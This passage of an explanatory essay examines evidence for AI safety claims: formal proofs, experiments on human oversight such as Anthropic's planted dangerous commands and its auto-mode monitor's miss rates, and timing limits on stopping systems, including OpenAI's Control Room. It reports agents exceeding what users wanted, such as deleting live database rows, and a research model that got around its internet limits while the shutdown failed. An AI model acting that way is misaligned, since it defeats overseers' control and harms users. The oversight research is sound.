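To be 99 percent sure of a million safe steps on this basis, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, establishing that by testing the world model would take about 300 million steps without an error.

Writing the specification is no easier. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could specify a simpler proxy, but a capable system might find a way to satisfy it while still doing harm.

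Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection about the world model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down, so others can challenge them.

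The last reply is the strongest. A developer who relies on tests assumes, often without saying so, that the test cases resemble real use. But a road test in snow exposes a car to real ice whether or not anyone thought to model it, so tests can reveal mistakes in the assumptions as well as in the car. The second reply is less convincing. A dangerous AI only needs to predict the results of its own plan, while a guarantee requires a model that holds for everything the system might do. People may also be unable to read or check the AI's knowledge of the world.

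Supporters and critics of the proposal both compare it to bridge engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The critique *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that the proposal resembles the way structural engineers model forces, but argues that it aims to go far beyond such methods. Engineers have measured the strength of steel many times, but nobody has comparable measurements of how millions of people will respond to an AI system.

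Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for human behavior by listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works if the list is complete, but a robot in a home may be unable to move at all if it must be safe whatever anyone does.

Where experts can't write a world model by hand, a machine has to learn it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that people can analyse formally, and points to methods for measuring how far a simplified model departs from the detailed one. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone can't show that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

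Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a backup system if any appear. They suggest running a system for a limited time before verifying it again. In the earlier example, running for 1,000 steps instead of a million raises the tolerable error per step to about 1 in 100,000. About 300,000 steps with no observed error would support that level.

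### Where a proof has to stop

Their more modest examples are much closer to what proofs can already do. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose its maker claims that nobody will use the machine to make a dangerous virus in the next five years.

A proof can settle whether the control software refuses every order that matches a list of forbidden sequences. Unlike any set of test orders, it covers all possible orders, including those from attackers who have studied the software.

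Someone then has to check that the machine runs the verified software and that its hardware behaves as modelled. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses this match between model and machine as one test of a proof's quality. Proofs about the hardware can help, but only an inspection can establish that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

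Biologists have to determine whether the list is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell us whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. If a dangerous sequence is missing from the list, the machine will make it without violating the specification.

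Customers might also split a forbidden sequence into pieces too short to match the list, order them from several companies and join them at home. A proof about one machine can't rule this out. The companies would have to compare their orders to detect it.

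## Experiments on human oversight

Few AI systems have been proven safe or tested enough to rule out rare harms, so their owners often rely on a person to review what the system does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in real use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them. A reviewer may well catch failures that the tests missed, and researchers can measure how often by giving reviewers errors to find.

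### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The rule is in Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint in full. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

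- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state, with a button or something similar.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Systems built into a product, such as a medical device, have until 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

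Langer and colleagues compare two ways to check whether a company complies. The first is a checklist, on which an auditor ticks off items such as a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias. A company whose overseers miss every error could still have all three, so a completed checklist is weak evidence that the oversight works. The second is an experiment that measures how many of the system's errors overseers detect and correctly override while monitoring it for a set time. This gives much better evidence, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

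For his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). If people can't, requiring oversight may make things worse, because it lends legitimacy to a flawed system. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it.

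### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic has published one of the largest tests of this kind. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on the user's computer and used to ask for permission by default. In August 2026 the company began replacing most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each command and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, which compared this check with human reviewers.

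A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.) The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. The automated check reviewed the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply these results:

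| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent when the command came early in a session, but about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout the session.

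The testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, so even if they approved every safe one, a safe command was at most 1.16 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one. Late in a session, that ratio was about 1.05. An approval was therefore almost no evidence that a command was safe, even though a company could truthfully say that a person had approved every command in these sessions.

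### Why the approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking without reading. They may be, but the figure is weak evidence of it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands will approve 99.9 percent of all commands, more than real users do. An approval rate can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones unless we know how many commands they should have rejected. In the experiment, the vendor knew the right answer to the planted prompt, so that prompt served as a positive control for the reviewer.

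Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is evidence that they don't approve whatever they are shown. Plans are also easier to form an opinion about than lines of shell code, and there are far fewer of them. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans. Measuring that would require planting bad plans among the ones users review.

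According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had already turned off some prompts at some point, either by bypassing permissions or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An auditor who confirmed that the product had an approval feature would therefore learn little about how often people had approved anything.

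### How far the result applies

The testers worked on somebody else's code in an environment made for the study, and developers might take more care with a command that could delete their own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. To match the automated check, developers reviewing their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

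Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how much skill varies between people. Everyone may catch about one in seven dangerous commands, or a seventh of people may catch nearly all of them and the rest almost none. The difference matters to employers, because in the second case they could choose better reviewers. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch fewer commands whose danger depended on some detail of the project.

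Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

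These sessions involved real projects, so the main objection to the experiment doesn't apply to them. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. The comparison is useful support for the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

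### Detection and false alarms

A reviewer who rejects every command will catch every dangerous one. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly stops. If $h$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of an approval, with the safe case on top, is

$$\frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{dangerous})} = \frac{1-f}{1-h}$$

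As evidence of danger, a rejection has a ratio of $h/f$. Anthropic didn't publish a false alarm rate for the testers, but users in real work reject 3 percent of prompts. If the testers wrongly rejected safe commands about that often, the ratio would be about 4.5, which is a rough estimate because it combines two groups of people. A rejection would then be some evidence that a command was dangerous, even though an approval was almost no evidence that it was safe.

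An earlier version of the automated check shows the trade-off between the two rates most clearly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the filter flagged. The researchers measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

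| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 actions the fast filter alone would stop about 93 of the 100 harmful ones and about 8,500 harmless ones. The two stages together would stop 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore raise the share of alarms that are correct from about 1 percent to 17 percent, but ten more harmful actions would get through. The two-stage miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

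When Claude is wrongly blocked, it has to attempt the task once more, so the software can tolerate quite a few wrong blocks. Human reviewers tolerate fewer false alarms, as Epic's sepsis alerts showed.

### Adding a person to an automated check

In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person's review to the check would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, or 943 of 1,053 cases, if either one could stop a command.

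The testers caught only 6 of the commands that the check missed. At their 13.6 percent detection rate, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to detect too. Two reviewers who miss the same things provide less protection than their separate detection rates suggest.

How well the combination works also depends on who makes the final decision. If a command ran unless both the tester and the check objected, only 137 commands (13 percent) would have been stopped. Real reviewers would probably do better, because a warning from the check would make them look more carefully. But a company that lets a hurried user dismiss every warning can lose much of the check's protection.

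*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that poorly designed combinations of people and AI do badly. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than it when the AI was better. This doesn't mean that AI made people perform worse than they would alone, and it didn't in the small GPT-4 trial described earlier.

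A user may still know something the software doesn't. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the earlier check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history, and only the user can confirm whether they have. The experiment didn't test this kind of knowledge, because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the tester wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

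### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

A person who accepts a wrong answer from a machine might also have accepted it from a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that tested whether the source makes a difference.

Each teacher saw an exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The experiment randomly varied which version each teacher saw and whether a label attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

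When teachers saw the harsh mark, their own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 percent of the gap under the human label. This is good evidence of automation bias, because only the label differed.

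But most of the uncorrected error would remain if a school replaced its AI graders with teachers who checked each other's marking. The original mark was 3 points too low, and the teachers left nearly half of that error in place even when the mark came from a colleague.

When the mark was lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference. The teachers' marks were 1.94 points from the fair mark with the human label and 1.82 with the AI label. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis of both groups together found that the label's effect differed between them. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* overstates the finding, because the evidence that teachers deferred more to the AI is limited to harsh marks.

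The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because some confidence intervals overlap. Still, the results give schools no reason to assume that the teachers most enthusiastic about using AI will be the best at overseeing it.

The list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, so a lack of expertise can't explain the teachers' mistakes. In a real classroom, the teacher has to decide which answers are correct, often when tired or short of time. Goulas and colleagues point out that this could lead teachers to rely more on the AI or to trust their own judgement instead.

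### Programmers and silent defects

Software developers now oversee AI agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. They found that developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the finished work. To save time, the developers took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct once it had passed its tests.

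*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well this shortcut works. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect that the study's built-in checks didn't detect. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 percent. They were far from idle in the other cases. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

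| What the programmer did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(The programmers fixed the other two by different routes, such as reading the code and editing it directly.)

In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the mistake. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should be zero. Programmers failed most often at this step, choosing a test that could reveal the mistake. In 23 cases, they did only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. A company that counted how often its staff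 ran extra tests would have recorded them in 92 percent of cases and missed this problem.

The detection rate also varied with the defect, from 8 percent for the hardest task to 75 percent for the easiest. The 39 percent figure is therefore specific to this mixture of defects and is not a general estimate of how well programmers oversee agents.

### Feeling in control

In 79 percent of the cases where the programmers missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so a manager would have learned very little about whether it was fixed by asking how confident they were.

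The researchers learned more by asking the programmers how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful for comparing a person's own tasks, but people who generally gave themselves higher ratings hadn't generally done more checking, so outsiders can't use the ratings to decide which of two reviewers is more careful.

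Better displays can also increase confidence without improving performance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record that an AI agent shows its user and tested the new version with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy. In an earlier study by the same researchers, one participant used an agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

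Drivers can misjudge their control in a similar way. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with automated steering. In each automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. Afterwards the drivers rated, among other things, whether they had had enough control.

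These ratings had no detectable relationship with how close the car had come to a collision. Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger turn of the wheel, which makes the driver more aware of having acted.

The drivers also felt that the car understood their intentions better when its steering resisted theirs less. But the car followed a fixed path and had no information about what the driver intended. Light steering alone gave people the impression that the car met the tracking condition for meaningful human control. The study was small, and George and colleagues call its results preliminary, but it is enough to show that a driver's feeling of control can't be assumed to measure actual control.

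Drivers' feeling of control is sometimes accurate. The simulator had one mode in which driver and car steered together and another in which control passed back and forth between them. Drivers reported more control in the first mode, and they also reacted sooner and stayed further from a collision. Interviewing drivers might therefore help designers choose between two types of steering, even if it can't establish that either is safe.

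### Where oversight works

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and point to studies in which human operators successfully caught errors by automated systems. They propose four conditions for effective oversight:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can do something that would prevent the harm.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose the right action.
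- *Self-control*: the overseer can stay attentive, make a decision and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to prevent the harm.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make the overseer morally responsible. An employer who gives an overseer a stop button but no way to know when to press it has provided only the first. The overseer also doesn't understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition.

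Expertise seems to help with epistemic access. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who called themselves beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that overseers need expertise in the work more than familiarity with the tool.

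Practice with feedback may help too. The programmers fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round, saw their results, and then fixed 51 percent in the second. More of their extra checks were relevant, and they were better at recognising what the checks showed, though they didn't run them more often. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the tasks. Some programmers had also begun to suspect a trap, and that suspicion might fade in ordinary work.

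The effect of seeing an obvious failure seems to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Overseers also need time. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the difference is simply the time it takes to fix something, but an employer who allows six minutes per task shouldn't expect the results of an eleven-minute review. (Some systems leave far less time to intervene than that.)

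The time spent on human review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If a system makes one error in 1,000 decisions and each review takes two minutes, reviewers spend about 33 hours checking decisions for every error it makes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that employers have to pay more to keep people vigilant as errors become rarer. Oversight costs less if reviewers can tell which cases the AI is likely to get wrong and concentrate on those.

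Some systems already divide the work this way. Sterz and colleagues describe a classifier that proposes a set of possible answers with at least a stated probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions. Similarly, auto mode goes back to asking the user after it blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session. This way, the user sees fewer prompts, and each is more likely to matter.

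People who only watch an AI system may lose the skills they need to oversee it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this worry to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. They recommend training, rotating people between jobs, and slowing users down at important decisions. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test these remedies, so an employer who adopts them still has to measure whether they work.

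### What a claim of effective oversight should report

Suppose a bank says that its loan officers effectively oversee an AI system that scores credit applications. The relevant harm is refusing a loan to someone who should have had one. The officers have the power to reverse any refusal.

The bank first needs a detection rate, which it can measure by adding wrong refusals to the officers' normal work and counting how many they reverse. If they reverse 80 out of 100, the true rate for refusals like these is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. The planted errors should include the kinds that the system makes, and the bank should report the rate for each kind separately, since an average could hide a kind that officers almost never catch.

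Planted errors should also be rare. Four of the six tasks in the programming study contained a defect, and people who expect defects will look for them. If the real system wrongly refuses one applicant in 500, a test that plants one wrong refusal in every five cases will probably make the officers look more vigilant than they are. Testing with rare errors takes longer, but the bank can spread it over several months of ordinary work.

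The experiment also needs to report how often the officers overturn correct refusals. An officer who approves every applicant would catch every incorrect refusal but could lose the bank a lot of money.

The report should state the working conditions behind these figures, including how many cases each officer handles in a day and how detection changes over a shift. An average taken only from the first hour would be little use to an applicant whose case is reviewed late in the day. Anthropic's testers did about three times better early in a session than late in one.

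*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The bank should therefore follow each planted case to its final outcome. If officers notice 80 percent of wrong refusals and reverse 90 percent of those, they correct 72 percent of all wrong refusals. Some attempted reversals might fail because a manager has to approve them and declines.

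To show that the officers help, the bank has to compare the system with and without them. The most useful figure is the number of errors that only the officers catch. In Anthropic's experiment this was 6 out of 116. A bank with a figure that low might do better to improve its software and give the officers fewer, harder cases.

The comparison should include how much human review each system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have thought the two were equivalent and might have hired too few reviewers.

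These measurements apply to the officers and the system version tested, so the bank would need to plant a new set of errors after each update.

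## Speed of operation and the ability to stop

Many AI systems act far too fast for the kind of review that usually lets a loan officer correct a wrong refusal a day later. People draw opposite conclusions from speed. A carmaker may argue that its car is safe because it reacts faster than a driver. A critic of autonomous weapons may argue that nobody controls a machine that fires in milliseconds. An AI company may argue that people control its models because they can stop one in seconds.

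A short reaction time is evidence that automatic braking is safe only if braking is usually the right reaction, which has to be measured separately. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes a fifth of a second after detecting an obstacle travels 6 metres before the brakes go on, while a car whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres. But if the car has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, braking quickly only gives the driver behind less warning.

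The claims about control require a comparison between two lengths of time.

### The timing condition

A person can prevent a harm by stepping in while a system runs only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the fault until the damage becomes irreversible. The other terms are the times people need to notice that something is wrong, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. The last term includes any delay in the system before the response takes effect.

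Some harms happen all at once, as when a missile hits an aircraft, while others build up over time. If a fault does damage at a rate $r$ and people can tolerate a total of $L$, then $t_{\text{harm}}$ is $L/r$.

Meeting the timing condition makes a rescue possible but doesn't guarantee one. Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and point out that each can fail. Sensing can rely on indicators that lag behind events, decision-makers can freeze, and an intervention can come at the wrong moment.

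### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault nearly destroyed the US trading firm Knight Capital. The fault was in a router, a program that sends customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The router was not AI, but the case shows how machine speed affects the timing condition.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where discontinued code became active again. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 small ones from retail customers, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the losses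 at more than $460 million and reports that they brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

On average, Knight sent about 1,500 orders and lost about $170,000 a second. If Knight could have tolerated a loss of $10 million, $t_{\text{harm}}$ was 59 seconds.

Knight's staff had much longer than that to notice a problem. From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began, staff knew something was wrong but didn't know what. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

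Knight Capital's router kept sending orders while staff looked for the cause. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, explains that the firm had set limits on the capital it would risk, but its monitoring tool was not linked to any control that would stop orders exceeding those limits. The SEC (2013) also faulted Knight for not adequately reviewing whether its controls worked.

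### A halt within 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system for stopping its own models while they are still in research. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, such as a training run, a test or a batch of data processing.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store used in checking permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If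 Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, but the company's public services use other methods.

This is useful evidence about $t_{\text{act}}$. The 35 seconds is a maximum, which is more informative than an average, and the design also deals with failures of the stopping system itself. But the clock starts when Control Room receives the order. Applying different delays to Knight's average rate shows how much the starting point matters:

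| Time from first faulty order to stop | Orders sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 52,000 | $6 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $51 million |
| 18 minutes 35 seconds | 1.65 million | $190 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million |

The third row uses times from an incident at OpenAI. In September 2026, before the company announced Control Room, one of its research models got around the limits on its internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. If a 35-second halt had followed immediately, detection and acknowledgement would still have taken up to 97 percent of the total time. In fact, the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

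(An AI research job doesn't lose money at Knight's rate, so the table can't show what 35 seconds would cost OpenAI. For a job that only writes essays in a sealed environment, 35 seconds is probably plenty.)

A company can stop a job faster if nobody has to read an alert and decide first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains its models during research. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The monitoring still has to detect the connection, so its detection time and miss rate matter more than the 35-second limit for stopping given in the headline.

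### How quickly drivers take over

The best measurements of human timing come from cars that drive themselves some of the time and signal the driver to take over when they can't handle a situation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds.

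Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or a vibration, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

Where the average time was longer, individual times also varied more. This matters because the drivers who crash are likely to be the slow ones. Suppose a car gives 8 seconds' warning and drivers need 3 seconds on average to take over, but one in 100 needs more than 8. A fleet that makes 10,000 take-over requests a day would then have 100 late take-overs a day.

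*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) lists this among the limits of the meta-analysis, along with participants knowing they were in an experiment. Drivers on a long commute may well be slower to take over. The meta-analysis also measured only how soon people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

According to Liang (2025), the same meta-analysis found that drivers with more time available generally take longer to resume control and perform better when they do. A carmaker that reports very fast take-overs may therefore have shown only that its cars give very little warning. A better test would give drivers as much warning as they will get on the road and count how many avoid the hazard.

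### Approving targets in seconds

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot uses radar and a set of rules to classify the objects it tracks. It can either fire automatically or recommend that its crew fire.

On 23 March a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. An inquiry by the British Ministry of Defence found that their training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than identifying false alarms. It also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

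The crew only had to do nothing, and a minute was enough time for that. But they had no reason to doubt the classification, and a longer wait would have helped mainly by giving them one.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, describes how radars had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the time the officer had to decide made no difference.

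In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by an AI system called Lavender before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Its sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

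If the officers' account is right, the check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man it had confused with a militant. An approval would then be almost no evidence that the system had the right man, even if the same check took 20 minutes. If the army's account is right, the approval followed a much longer examination, and 20 seconds may have been enough for the last step. Determining which account is true would require records of what the officers saw, how many targets they rejected and how many approved targets were mistakes, because the time alone can't settle it.

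### Slow systems without control

Giving people more time to review an AI system's decisions may not help them stop its mistakes. Suppose a city uses an AI system to pick families for fraud investigations, and a caseworker has a week to review each name. If the caseworker sees only a name and a score, the extra time won't help them tell whether the score is wrong. A caseworker who does find a mistake still can't prevent the investigation without the authority to remove the name.

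In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it leaves open when the human can intervene. It also leaves open four questions that aren't about time: who is involved, where in the process they are, what they can see, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect.

They also ask whether the machine waits for an instruction before acting or acts unless someone halts it. If it waits, the timing condition is easy to meet, because the harm can't begin until someone approves the action. But the reviewer may still approve actions without checking them, especially after many prompts.

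### Limits set in advance

Stock market circuit breakers, like the settings of an automatic emergency brake, are limits people set in advance for a system too fast to supervise. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading stops for the day. Regulators had months to choose these limits, which replaced looser ones after prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in May 2010. The circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020.

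Nobody could follow every trade on those days, but the halts reflected human decisions about how much panic to allow before trading paused. The people responsible knew what the rule would do and could change it if it worked badly. This arrangement comes much closer to meeting the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful control than having a person watch a screen that changes too fast to read.

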